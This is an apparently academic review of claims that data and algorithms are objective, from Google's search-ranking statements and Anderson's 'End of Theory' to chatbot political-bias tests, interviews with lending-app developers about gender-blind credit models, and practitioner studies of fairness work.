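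An honest opinion can be impartial, so "objective" and "opinion" don't have to contradict each other. The deliberate demotion is harder to reconcile with another statement from 2004. After people complained that a search for "Jew" returned an antisemitic website, Google said it found the result offensive, but that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes", as H2O's *Google Search for ‘Jew’* records. Google was able to lower a site's ranking, as it had told the Oklahoma court, so it was choosing not to intervene. The policy is defensible, because a search engine that removes one offensive site will face demands to remove many others. But people at Google chose it, and the statement about objectivity hid their choice.

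Google later softened part of the claim. It used to say in its explanation of search results that algorithms "automatically determined" a site's ranking. In May 2007, according to a reader's post in Slashdot's *Google Outlines the Role of Its Human Evaluators*, it changed the wording to say that ranking "relies heavily on" algorithms. Yet when an offensive picture of Michelle Obama appeared in its image results, Google again said that its employees' beliefs and preferences did not affect the results, The Independent reported.

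The legal argument returned in 2012, when *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* defended Google's right to decide how to present information, even if it put some results ahead of others. Poynter (2012) reported that Google had commissioned the paper while companies including Yelp and TripAdvisor were accusing it of favouring its own content.

Porter's account explains some of this. Google faced suspicion from website owners, advertisers and people offended by its results, and saying that a machine had decided was a convenient defence against all of them. But the Corps of Engineers had to show its calculations to hostile readers, so outsiders could check whether it had followed its own rules. Google kept most details of its ranking secret, and outsiders mostly had to take its word that it had done the same. Google also changed its description to suit the audience, so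 these statements are weak evidence of what its engineers believed.

### "The numbers speak for themselves"

The most quoted statement of the belief that data is objective comes from *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), an essay in *Wired* by the magazine's editor. Anderson argued that very large data sets were making the scientific method obsolete, and wrote that "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." Scientists normally propose an explanation and then test it. Anderson thought they could now skip the explanation, let computers search for patterns, and treat correlation as enough.

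One of Anderson's main examples was Google, which could rank a page without knowing why it was good and translate a language without understanding it. His leading scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species of bacteria. Venter knew almost nothing about how these organisms looked or lived, but a sequence that matched nothing in the database had to come from a new species, and its similarity to known sequences allowed some guesses about that species.

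The example doesn't support the conclusion. Inferring a new species from an unfamiliar sequence requires a theory of how DNA differs between species. Without that theory, a researcher couldn't tell a new species from a harmless variation or a sequencing error.

Computer scientists objected almost at once. *The End of Theory?* (2008), a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, called the essay a new low point for *Wired*. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, made a more telling objection. Anderson had quoted him as saying, "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig calls the statement silly and denies having said it. *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked him about a similar quotation before publication, and he had corrected them.

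Norvig actually believed that a computer can often learn a model from data faster than a person can work one out. The learned model still rests on assumptions. For example, if a coin comes up heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses, anyone who predicts a 51.3% chance of heads on the next toss is assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the coin. Norvig also retells a story in which a student randomly wires a neural network so that it will have no preconceptions about how to play noughts and crosses. His teacher, Marvin Minsky, shuts his eyes "so that the room will be empty", to show that the network still has preconceptions even though the student doesn't know what they are.

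Norvig wrote *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* with two other researchers the following year. One of them, Fernando Pereira, also rejected Anderson's essay, arguing that without assumptions built into the statistical model, the patterns would be mere coincidences. So two of the best-known advocates of collecting more data publicly denied that data made theory unnecessary. Norvig did agree with Anderson that much more data changes what researchers can do.

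When Norvig met Anderson later that summer, Anderson explained, "I was going for a reaction." The essay is therefore poor evidence of what Google's researchers, or perhaps even Anderson, thought, though it is better evidence of what an editor expected to excite readers. Published texts can show who was making a claim and what audience they wanted to impress or reassure, but not how many engineers agreed with it or whether any of them had it in mind when choosing a label. Researchers have to ask or watch developers to find that out, as Smith did with the makers of lending apps.

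### The critics and the trade association

Anderson's sentence became the critics' main example. boyd and Crawford, who both worked at Microsoft Research, defined Big Data as a combination of technology, analysis and "mythology". By this last term they meant a widespread belief that large data sets offer a higher form of knowledge, with "the aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". They quoted Anderson at length and called his dismissal of other disciplines "a tell" that revealed an arrogant undercurrent in many debates about Big Data.

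Their argument against the belief is stronger than their evidence that it was widespread. Before analysing social media posts, a researcher has to clean them, which means deciding which attributes to count and which to ignore. The tools also limit what researchers can study. In 2012, Twitter and Facebook had poor archives and search functions, which made older posts hard to get, so researchers tended to study recent events. And when researchers combine several data sets, the gaps and errors in each can compound those in the others.

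A year later, in Harvard Business Review's *The Hidden Biases in Big Data*, Crawford defined "data fundamentalism" as the notion that correlation always indicates causation and that massive data sets always reflect objective truth. She named Anderson as someone who embraced the idea. The word "always" makes the claim so strong that few people would defend it, and Norvig had already rejected a milder one.

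Gitelman and Jackson made a more moderate case in the same period. They wrote that they were not calling objectivity bad or mythical. They thought hardly anyone would deny, after a moment's thought, that people shape data before using it, and they compared "raw data" to "jumbo shrimp", another contradictory phrase that people use without difficulty. They saw a danger that people would accept that data is shaped and then forget it when talking about data. They quoted an IBM advertisement in which the company boasted that data was "actually telling us where the world is going". The advertisement shows that IBM thought the idea would sell, though its engineers may have read it as ordinary marketing.

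In a 2013 reply, Project DISCO (the Disruptive Competition Project) accused Crawford of attacking straw men. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobbying group whose members have included Google and Facebook, runs the project. Project DISCO argued that everyone who works with statistics already knows that data can be biased, and that this is no reason to stop using statistics.

The reply is persuasive on that point. Its author accepts that "no data set is ever perfect", which is enough to reject the data-objectivity belief in the form Crawford attacked. The author then adds, "but the more you have, the closer to 'truth' you can get". This presents larger data sets as the way to compensate for bias, so the author defends the more-data belief while denying that anybody holds such views.

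Crawford had pointed out that Twitter's users were disproportionately young, urban and well-off. Collecting ten times as many of their posts would give a more precise picture, but one still skewed toward them. The reply's counterexample was the protests then taking place in Gezi Park in Istanbul. About 90% of the tweets using the protesters' hashtags came from users in Turkey. This figure shows which country the users were in, but Crawford's point was about their age and wealth.

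The reply also insists that "big data doesn't discriminate" because only people do. This is true in the sense that software has no prejudices of its own, which Crawford had no need to deny. But it is wrong if it means that a company can find discrimination only by examining the intentions of the people who use the data. Under the Toronto school boards' alphabetical lists, Chinese-Canadian pupils got their teachers last without anyone having to intend it.

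The straw-man charge is half right. Crawford exaggerated the industry's belief that data is objective, at least compared with what informed people in the industry would say when challenged. But Project DISCO's post supports Crawford's claim that the industry believes more data corrects bias. One blog post is limited evidence about an industry, but this one has some value because it was meant to show that the industry's views were reasonable.

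### Bias as partisan slant

In American politics, complaints about biased technology often concern favouritism towards one party. In May 2016 the website Gizmodo reported that some of the people who edited Facebook's list of trending news had suppressed conservative stories. Three months later Facebook responded to the suspicion as Porter would predict, by reducing the role of human judgement. It dismissed the editors and left most of the work to software. The list became less accurate, and within days it was promoting a false story about the television presenter Megyn Kelly.

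In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order criticized a system that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Google's Gemini had produced such images in early 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that made no sense.

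The pictures were inaccurate by any standard. But the order also listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideological concepts it objected to. Researchers who study algorithmic bias worry that a system will reproduce discrimination recorded in its training data. The order mainly warned that developers who try to correct for this will distort the facts. Both sides call the result they fear "bias", so they may disagree about whether a correction removes bias or adds it.

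OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political slant later that year. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. A language model graded the answers for faults such as volunteering a political opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure would be small even if ChatGPT's political answers were often slanted, because most users' questions are not about politics.

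Anthropic's November 2025 test of political even-handedness used 1,350 pairs of prompts for help with the same task, written from opposing political positions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being tested, graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. Its grades put it at 94% even-handed, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic checked the grading with two other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

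These tests depart from what Google told the public in 2004. Both companies treated neutrality as something developers have to train for and then measure, and neither argued that its model was neutral because a machine wrote the answers. The measurements still depend on choices about which topics are political and what counts as a balanced answer. They also provide very little information about algorithmic bias in the sense of unfair treatment of groups. A model could write equally good essays for Republicans and Democrats and still give lower ratings to job applicants with names common among Black Americans.

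The dispute in 2026 over "race-neutral" technology is about that second kind of bias. *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'* (Thakur, 2026) compares social media companies' moderation rules with an April 2026 Supreme Court decision that made it much harder to challenge electoral maps that weaken the influence of minority voters. Thakur cites reports that Facebook's software treated hate speech against white and Black people the same way, although the abuse aimed at people of colour was more severe, and argues that Meta chose such rules partly to avoid criticism from conservatives.

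The disagreement is about whether neutrality means applying one rule to everyone or protecting everyone equally well. Suppose a company has a single rule banning all insults about race, and its software misses a tenth of them. If Black users receive five times as many of these insults as white users, they will also see five times as many missed insults. Thakur would judge the rule by that outcome and wants companies to take race into account. A defender of the single rule could answer that any alternative requires the company to decide which groups deserve more protection, and that people will reasonably disagree about which ones do.

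Thakur also cites research which found that moderation systems may demote or remove posts in which people of colour discuss racism, because the software mistakes discussion of hate speech for hate speech. A supporter of race-neutral rules has no reason to defend those removals, since the software is failing at the job its designers gave it.

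## Interviews with developers of lending apps

Smith interviewed people who build, run or fund lending apps. Many trusted machine learning to be objective, left gender out of their models and regarded the results as fair. Some also acknowledged that the models pick up gender anyway.

### Who took part

The apps lend small sums, usually at high interest and for short periods, to people in countries such as Kenya, India, Mexico and the Philippines. Smith invited more than 160 people and interviewed 25 of them between August 2023 and February 2024, for about an hour each. According to Smith's Oxford doctoral thesis, which covers the same interviews more fully, the interviewees worked for or with 18 companies. Twelve were company leaders, five were both leaders and data scientists, two were data scientists only, four were investors or funders, and two were researchers at organisations that invest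 in such companies. Fifteen were based in the United States, five in India, two in Europe, one in Kenya and two elsewhere. Eighteen were men. The names below are pseudonyms.

Only seven of the 25 interviewees had a data science role, so the study is as much about the people who run lending apps as about those who build the models. It also can't show how far Silicon Valley's outlook has spread. Smith chose these companies partly for their roots in Silicon Valley, and most of the ten interviewees outside the United States had some tie to it, such as an American employer or degree. The study had no comparison group, such as managers at Kenyan banks.

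The interviewees had reasons to be careful. Some people consulted company lawyers before agreeing to be interviewed, and others withdrew when they didn't get approval. Smith was also working on gender and AI for the US government's aid agency at the time, and worried that her link to a funder would affect the answers. A cautious executive is likely to say the company's model is fair, so admissions that reflect badly on a company are more believable than assurances that its model is neutral.

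### "Leave it to the machine"

Dante works for a company that builds scoring models for lenders around the world. He told Smith that the company's program picks the variables that carry the most information about repayment, overlap least with other variables and stay stable over time. Customers with more than 12 finance apps are over twice as risky as those with fewer than five. People who take unusually many selfies also have worse repayment records. Dante wondered whether vanity was the reason, but said the company doesn't try to explain such patterns.

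This is close to what Chris Anderson recommended in *Wired*, and it is sensible up to a point, because a lender can profit from a reliable pattern without understanding it. But a company that doesn't know why selfies predict default can't tell whether it is measuring vanity, youth, or something else it would be embarrassed to use.

Other interviewees believed the software was impartial as well as perceptive. Rohan, a senior executive at an Indian lender, said machine learning takes the subjectivity out of decisions. Sarah, a leader at a lender in East Africa, said it "removes any bias because there's no human being" reading applicants' messages. Chris, who runs a scoring company from Europe, loved that there was "no prejudice to it".

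Sarah's remark is almost a definition of the belief that algorithms are neutral. It is also partly true. Sarah admitted to judging visitors by their appearance before looking at any data, and a program with no information about an applicant's appearance can't do that, though it can still be unfair in other ways.

Amir, the co-founder of another Indian lender, expressed the belief that data is objective most clearly when he said, "I always believe data is the truth. Data will never lie." He was explaining why his company doesn't ask about religion, caste or race, but that policy is hard to reconcile with his belief. If data is always true, using facts about caste should do no harm. Leaving them out makes sense only if accurate information can lead to unfair decisions, and in that case Amir should also worry about income and job type.

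Smith writes that both beliefs were pervasive but does not say how many people held them. The paper quotes four people on the objectivity of machines and two on the truth of data, with Sarah in both groups. None of the questions listed in Smith's thesis is about whether algorithms or data are objective, so these people probably raised the idea themselves. If so, their remarks are better evidence of what they believe than agreement with a statement on a questionnaire would be.

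### Is more data better?

There is less evidence that lenders believe "more data is better." Smith's paper lists this among the ideas they took from Silicon Valley, but doesn't quote anyone saying it.

In an interview for the thesis, Rakesh, who founded a company operating in Thailand and Pakistan, told Smith that "Data is king". Michael, an investor, said that details such as how people pay for petrol or send money abroad help build a profile of them, much as watching tennis suggests that someone is more likely to buy a Rolex than a Casio. Several interviewees described gathering data from as many sources as possible, including phone companies, credit bureaus and data brokers.

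Rakesh's remark means that data is important, but he could still think some of it is useless. Michael was talking about extra variables, not extra borrowers or better coverage of neglected groups. Google had tightened the privacy rules for apps in its Play store, so lenders may also have been searching for new sources to replace phone data that they could no longer get.

The interviews are good evidence that some lenders hold the first two beliefs, and weaker evidence that they think more data makes a model more accurate. They are no evidence that lenders think more data makes a model fairer. Neither text quotes anyone saying so, and Chris said nearly the opposite about gender and other personal details, which the company avoids because they "can bring bias into the game".

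### Models without gender

Interviewees moved easily from trusting algorithms to excluding gender from the data. Amir's company doesn't collect it, in order to be "unbiased to the core". Suraj, who works in California for a lender with global operations, said that ignoring gender is "very fair in that way", and Sarah said that it gives every applicant a level playing field. Chris described the company's model as "completely gender agnostic, color agnostic, race agnostic" because it is just a statistical algorithm. Chris thus presented fairness through unawareness, which means leaving out such attributes, as a consequence of the algorithm's neutrality.

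In what Smith calls the "objective algorithm paradox", developers who believe that machine learning is objective make their models blind to gender, which hides the ways gender still affects the model, so discrimination continues. Smith uses the related term "encoded gender norms" to describe what the model learns. Phone data, scoring variables and access to the app all differ between men and women. A developer who ignores these differences builds existing gender roles into the scores, which can then reinforce those roles.

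Suppose a husband handles a family's money. His phone records the household's income and payments, while his wife's phone shows almost nothing. If she applies for a loan, the app may score her as someone without a steady income, even though it has no data on her gender and every message it analyzes is genuine. If it rejects her, she has less chance to start a business and build a financial record of her own.

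Several interviewees knew that a model could learn gender from other variables. Gary, who leads a company lending in Asia, said of gender, "It definitely gets learned." Kumar, a data scientist in India, said that income and type of employment carry information about it. Prashanth, also in India, said that favouring people with stable jobs was unavoidable. John, the head of a large lender, argued that there is no need to add gender as a variable because the model can probably infer it. This is a reasonable argument about what the model needs, but it also implies that leaving gender out doesn't stop a model from using it.

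Rohan, who had praised machine learning for removing subjectivity, also told Smith that a lender will "gravitate" towards men unless it makes a conscious effort not to. Both statements can be true if "objective" means that the model treats the same facts the same way for every applicant. Such a model can still favour men because their incomes and jobs score better. Smith's account of people whose faith in the machine stops them seeing the problem therefore fits Sarah and Chris better than Rohan or Kumar.

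### Women repay better and borrow less

Over half of the lending companies told Smith roughly what share of their borrowers were women. Smith compared these figures with each country's place in the World Economic Forum's 2024 gender equality ranking, which runs from 1 (most equal) to 146.

| Country | Women's share of borrowers | Equality rank |
|---|---|---|
| India | 20–30% | 129 |
| Kenya | about 35% | 75 |
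| Mexico | close to 50% | 33 |
| Philippines | close to 50% | 25 |

Interviewees also said that women tended to have smaller loans and were more likely to repay, and to repay on time. Dante said this was true everywhere, "full stop." Kamal, who runs an Indian lender, thought lending to women made business sense, but said "that's not what people do."

These are spoken estimates, and no company gave Smith its records. Some companies may not have had records of loans by gender. Kumar said his team generally hadn't looked at lending by gender and that the question had never come up, and Chris didn't track gender. Still, the two estimates from India came from different companies and roughly agree.

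Smith argues that the pattern points to possible discrimination and to a market inefficiency, since lenders are missing good customers. That may be right, but the figures don't establish it. Interviewees gave several reasons why fewer women apply. Sarah said that if a Kenyan household has two phones, the better one goes to the head of the family. Rohan said that in India the man usually applies. If 70% of applicants are men, 70% of borrowers would be men even if the app approved everyone. A good repayment rate among women who got loans also doesn't prove that the women the app refused would have repaid.

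Lucy, who works for an organisation that funds and studies digital lenders, had seen data on applicants as well as borrowers. She told Smith that at nearly all the lenders her organisation had worked with, men and women who received loans had similar credit scores. But among applicants, women scored higher, and lenders were turning them down "for other reasons". Lucy suspected unconscious bias among staff or gaps in women's data. These rejections are more worrying than a low share of female borrowers, because the women had applied and the lender itself had rated them highly. If staff are overruling good scores, though, the remedy might be to automate more of the decision.

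Smith found that the gender gap varied more between countries than between companies, which suggests that the developers' outlook isn't the main reason for it. One company that lends to farmers has mostly female customers in Thailand, where many men work in factories and women run the farms. In Pakistan, almost all the people who run farms are men. The company's leaders presumably have the same beliefs about data in both countries.

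Developers' beliefs may affect whether a lender tries to change its mix of borrowers. One company in East Africa had begun to offer credit scoring through basic phones, partly to reach more women. More often, interviewees did not think they were responsible for solving unequal access to phones.

### What lenders mean by "fair"

Most interviewees insisted that their systems were fair. Lucy said that lenders usually answer this way and then can't explain what they are measuring fairness against. Smith's thesis identifies several definitions in use besides unawareness:

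- Open access, which Rakesh described as a system "open to anyone" who has a phone and can download the app.
- Social benefit, as when Suraj said that every loan is fair if the product serves people such as day labourers and handcart pullers.
- Accuracy, meaning that the model predicts repayment correctly for each protected group.
- Equal loss ratios, meaning that no group brings in more revenue than its losses justify.

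A lender can meet the first two definitions whatever its model does. If an app rejected every woman, women could still download it, and its loans could still help male labourers. Accuracy and loss ratios are more useful because a lender could check them and find that it had failed.

John defended accuracy and used "bias" in the statistical sense, meaning that a model would be biased if it were consistently wrong about women. Women in the countries where his company lends have less money than men on average, so he thought it was correct to give them lower scores, even though the scores reflect inequality.

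To apply John's standard, a company has to compare its predictions with actual outcomes separately for women and men, which requires knowing each borrower's gender. The model might also fail the standard. If women repay better than men with the same income, a model that learns mostly from men could overstate women's risk, which is bias by John's own definition. Smith cites an experiment in which Chioda and colleagues, working with a large lender, built a separate model for women. It approved 12.3% of the women whom a single model for everyone would have rejected, while only 4% of women lost an approval.

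Accuracy has another weakness in lending because the lender's terms affect the outcome. If an app rates someone as risky and charges a higher interest rate, the extra cost may cause the default it predicted. The prediction then looks accurate, although the borrower might have repaid a cheaper loan.

Megan, a leader at a company based in California, was the only interviewee who explicitly described using a fairness metric. It was the loss ratio:

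loss ratio = money lost to defaults / revenue from borrowers.

Suppose a lender collects $100,000 in interest and fees from women and loses $10,000 to defaults, a ratio of 10%. It collects $400,000 from men and loses $80,000, a ratio of 20%. By Megan's standard, the women are paying too much for the risk they pose, and the lender should reduce their interest rates or raise the men's until the ratios match. If the women's defaults stayed at $10,000, cutting the revenue from them to $50,000 would bring their ratio to 20%.

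So the metric can reveal overcharging, and in this example it helps the group that repays better. But late fees count as revenue. If men paid enough of them, their ratio would also fall to 10%, and the metric would show no difference between men who often pay late and women who don't. The ratio also covers only people who received loans, so a lender could refuse 90% of women and 10% of men and still have equal loss ratios.

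Megan's team mostly compared groups by credit score and loan size, and focused less on comparing men with women. It didn't aim for equal approval rates, a goal Megan called "a very black and white way to look at it". No interviewee defined fairness as giving men and women an equal chance of approval.

Sean, who leads data science at another Californian company, wanted a formula but didn't have one. His team picked people at random, looked at their scores and asked whether they seemed fair. He called this weak and said, "I know how terrible this sounds." Rohan's company had senior staff review its models for unintended bias. Interviewees generally didn't answer the question about how their team makes sure that its model is fair, even though Smith had sent it in advance, so probably few companies were measuring fairness. Some may have run tests that their interviewees didn't know about or mention.

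### Investors and profit

Financial pressure explains some of this. Venture capital investment in financial technology fell by 42% in 2023, and Gary thought nearly every company Smith was talking to was losing money. Hannah, a researcher at an organisation that invests in lenders, had pressed the lenders to do more about fairness. They replied that they had agreed growth targets with their investors, which could lead them to favour customers who already had plenty of data. Checking for fairness or building models for excluded people would take more resources. Kumar said a company trying to make money can't push fairness across income bands.

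Profit can also change what the model predicts. Two large lenders told Smith that a customer's lifetime value was a key part of their credit assessment. If men take bigger loans and pay more late fees, as interviewees reported, a model built to select for lifetime value could score them higher even though women repay better. Smith did not see the models and offers this as a possibility.

Smith cites a study showing how this happened at a Chinese lending platform without any mistake about risk. After the platform introduced machine learning to set interest rates, women paid higher rates, although they were not rated as riskier. They were less sensitive to price, so the platform could earn more by charging them more. That would have been just as profitable if its developers had understood that data reflects social conditions.

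### The lenders' case

Lenders have good answers to some of the criticism. John argued that lending is a poor way to correct inequality because a loan to someone who can't repay it harms the borrower. Smith agrees that equal lending to men and women shouldn't necessarily be the goal, since it could leave people with debts they can't pay. This is a good reason to refuse people who wouldn't repay, but it doesn't justify turning away women who would have repaid, or failing to find out how often that happens.

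The law also limits what lenders can do. About half of the world's countries ban gender discrimination in lending, and Smith writes that lenders in Kenya and India are not allowed to use sex in loan decisions. Kumar said his company's board was "pretty stern" about keeping gender out. A lender that responded to critics of gender-blind models by adding gender as a variable could be breaking the law.

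The apps also reach people whom banks don't serve. One interviewee in India estimated that a fifth of the company's borrowers, about two million people, were new to credit. Smith accepts that the apps have expanded access to loans overall, and her survey of borrowers in Kenya found benefits as well as problems. An imperfect app may still be an improvement for someone whom a bank would have turned away. This is a fair argument against shutting the apps down, but it doesn't justify leaving their errors uncorrected.

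### Did the beliefs shape the apps?

Some interviewees themselves connected their beliefs to the design of their apps. Chris said that the company's founder wanted a lender that didn't discriminate, and that the way to do this was to let algorithms work on phone data. People's own explanations deserve some weight, but they can also be later justifications. Chris told Smith that this freedom from prejudice had also been a selling point, helping to attract a venture capital investor.

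A bigger difficulty is that Smith describes no company that uses gender as an input to its model, so there is no way to tell whether lenders who don't believe machines are neutral build different models. Kumar's case suggests that they may not. He said, "I don't think the models are that fair", and he knew that other variables carried information about gender, yet his company left gender out like the rest because its board was concerned about risk.

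Smith names other causes besides belief: avoidance because of regulation, and a feeling that inequality between men and women isn't the lender's responsibility. The interviews can't show how much each cause matters.

The belief that data is objective may explain more about what lenders fail to check than about what they put in their models. A lender that is banned from using gender to decide who gets a loan may still be allowed to compare results for men and women afterwards. Some Indian lenders already record gender when they verify customers' identities, and could make that comparison without including gender in the model. Someone who thinks a machine can't be prejudiced has little reason to do this, but so does someone who is short of staff or afraid of what they might find. Smith points out that a company that doesn't track gender can say it didn't know about any discrimination.

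Comparing the same lender in countries with and without a ban would be a better test. If the lender left gender out everywhere, the law could not be the whole explanation, although using one design in every country might be cheaper.

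## What other practitioners say causes bias and how they respond

Smith's interviewees worked in one industry, and most of them were not data scientists. Unlike them, the developers quoted in other studies seldom call data objective. Many blame data for bias, though their usual remedy is to collect more of it.

### Product teams in 2019

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2019) examined how commercial teams dealt with unfairness, about which little was known at the time. The researchers interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at ten major companies, working on products that included web search, chatbots, image captioning and software that marks essays. They then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. The study predates today's large language models, so it is better evidence of how the habit of fixing data took hold than of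 current practice.

Most interviewees said their teams looked first to the training data, rather than the model, when they wanted to make a product fairer. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team had tried to fix unfairness in a product. Of these, 73% (about 41 of all 267 respondents) said their team had tried collecting more training data, the most common remedy.

Those 41 people didn't necessarily think all extra data would help. "Collecting more training data" could mean more examples from the same source or examples of people the data had missed, and the interviews suggest that teams often wanted the second kind. An engineer who worked on essay marking said the program needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the company's data. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect from, because paying people to score every essay would cost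 too much.

This request makes sense if the human scorers are fair. But a designer on the same team said they suspected that irrelevant factors influenced the scorers. If so, new essays would have the same faulty labels as the old ones. The engineer in Suresh and Guttag's story about hiring had the same problem.

Teams also fixed data problems without collecting more data. One image captioning system often described female doctors as nurses, and a developer traced the mistake to imbalances in the training data. The team replaced both words with "healthcare professional", which stopped the insulting captions but made captions for all doctors and nurses vaguer.

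Some interviewees had doubts that data could not resolve. A technical director said that models assume "the past is similar to the future" and wondered who had the right to decide that the future should be different. Someone with this worry does not see data as a neutral guide to what a system should do.

In the study, users held the clearest belief in objectivity. A search for "CEO" mostly returned pictures of white men, and a web search team experimented with ways to change this. Many users disliked the idea of the company "manipulating" the results. According to the product manager, they saw image search as an objective window into society. A search company therefore has a commercial reason to call its results objective, even if its engineers know they aren't.

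Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had received bad press, and asked people to pass the invitation on. They acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually keen to fix unfairness, so the practices they found were probably better than the industry average at the time.

### What stopped the teams

Teams that wanted more data often didn't know how much they needed. A product manager described the process as "hope and trial and error", and a developer on the same team said it could take two weeks to get an answer. Another team treated data collection as a last resort because of the cost.

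Sometimes developers didn't know what was missing. Customers complained that an image captioner recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major ones from others. One of its developers knew what Beyoncé looked like, but couldn't choose pictures of a Taiwanese star whose face they didn't know.

Many teams couldn't compare groups because they had no record of people's race or gender. School rules and privacy law typically prevent companies that work with American schools from collecting this information. A team that made hiring software built a program, the "SETHtimator", to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team decided not to use it, and a data scientist described it as buggy. Lenders that don't record gender have the same problem.

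Most interviewees said that their companies generally did not reward work on fairness, and that they often did this work in their own time. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Several interviewees also feared annoying users, because a change could improve a fairness measure but make the product worse for someone who had been happy with it.

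People on a team that does nothing about bias may still suspect that their system is biased. In the survey, about half of the respondents who were asked said that their team had found no fairness problems, but 80% of that half suspected that it had missed some. These respondents may have lacked the time, data or permission to look.

### Newer interviews

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ask similar questions. The most useful is *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), because its interview invitations didn't mention fairness and so were less likely to attract people who already cared about it. The researchers interviewed 26 people about projects in 23 countries. Twelve defined fairness in terms of data (for example, as having balanced data), ten in terms of the model's behavior, and four as an ethical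 responsibility.

When asked for an example from their own work, 13 of the 26 practitioners described a problem with data. An engineer in Ecuador, for example, had used a data set from the United States, and the model kept making mistakes about Black people. The data didn't adequately cover the people the model was used on, so using local pictures would be a reasonable remedy.

Another participant said, "If data is fair, the model is fair". This is a form of the algorithm-neutrality belief, in which the model adds no unfairness of its own. The same person considered a model for Covid-19 data fair if its accuracy was above 80%. As in the loan-scoring example, high overall accuracy can hide poor results for a small group.

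The interviewers gave a definition of fairness, with examples, to participants who were unfamiliar with the idea, including one who had never heard of it. These explanations may have influenced some of the more sophisticated answers later in the interviews.

In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), another set of industry interviews, most participants took a similarly narrow view, equating unfairness with measurable bias in a model or an imbalance in a data set. By that definition, the Chinese lending platform's model could have been fair even though the platform charged women higher rates.

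Other developers take a broader view. De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, studied four projects at a software company based in Brazil, including a sign-language translator and a robot that applies lipstick. They interviewed 25 people in 2024 and identified six warning signs of bias:

- unbalanced data
- a simplified picture of where people will use the system, such as training only on photographs with plain backgrounds
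- unsuitable measures of success
- unsystematic testing
- developers who don't consider how users differ
- teams whose members are too alike

Only the first is purely about data. One participant warned that a model could reach 90% accuracy while getting an entire class of examples wrong. Another pointed out that a label can depend on the perception of the engineer who assigns it, which contradicts the belief that data is objective.

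However, the interviewers read out eight kinds of bias, including "design bias", "historical bias" and "model bias", and asked people whether they had seen them. They also tried to include people from under-represented groups. So the study is good evidence that developers recognise several causes when asked about them, but weaker evidence that they would think of these causes unprompted, under a deadline.

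*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral thesis, draws on interviews with about ten people who develop, manage or advise on AI. They blamed bias on historical inequality, commercial pressure and their own habits of thought. One said, "When you feed a system human history, you're also feeding it human prejudice." Another said that developers want to believe in their models, and that this makes faults harder to see. The participants included an "inclusive AI strategist" and consultants on AI ethics, who were unlikely to call data neutral.

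Ethnographers have also met engineers who don't fit the stereotype of believing that data is objective. The anthropologist Nick Seaver found during fieldwork that people who build music recommendation systems spoke openly about judgement and taste. Music may encourage this, because nobody thinks there is one correct song to play next. A lender can check whether someone repaid a loan, so a record of repayment looks much more like a plain fact.

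These samples are too small, and too scattered around the world, to show what share of Silicon Valley holds any of these views. But they make it unlikely that Amir, who told Smith that data never lies, is typical of people who build machine-learning systems. The participant who thought fair data guarantees a fair model may be more typical, since many of the others also began with the data.

### The low status of data work

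*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) found that the industry does not reward the people who collect and check data, as one would expect it to if it revered data. The researchers, who worked at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. All the practitioners worked on applications where mistakes can be dangerous, such as detecting cancer or landslides.

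Of these practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes harm later on. For example, developers used clean images to train models to detect eye disease, and the models then failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. Developers tend to notice such problems late, because a model trained and tested on clean images scores well until it is used in a clinic.

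The practitioners knew that data quality mattered. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute its neglect to incentives and habits, including treating data as abundant and expendable, a habit from the "big data" era. Companies can want enormous amounts of data and still regard the work of producing it as menial.

The belief that data is objective might contribute to this. People who think data simply records what is there may also think that collecting it takes no judgement and deserves no particular credit. A simpler explanation is that a new model brings more prestige than a carefully checked spreadsheet, and the interviews do not distinguish between the two explanations.

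Data workers can be blamed for bias despite their low status. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of outsourced data labelling in India, argues that claims about neutral models shift responsibility for bias onto the supposed subjectivity of the people who label the data. It also cites research showing that tools and task instructions shape labellers' work. If workers are instructed to mark every man in a suit as a "professional", the resulting bias comes from the instructions rather than the workers' opinions.

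### The LeCun and Gebru dispute

In June 2020, practitioners argued over whether data was to blame when PULSE, a tool from Duke University, turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. VentureBeat reported that the tool also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave white features to Asian women. LeCun's first tweet blamed biased data, because the training set was made up mainly of white faces. Gebru replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

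LeCun answered that he had made no such reduction. If he had meant that data was the only cause, he wrote, he would have said "*only* when data is biased". The Gradient, an online AI magazine, reproduces the thread in which he went on to list five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the architecture of the model, the objective function and how people deploy the system. (Features are variables, and the objective function is what training tries to optimise, such as the average penalty.)

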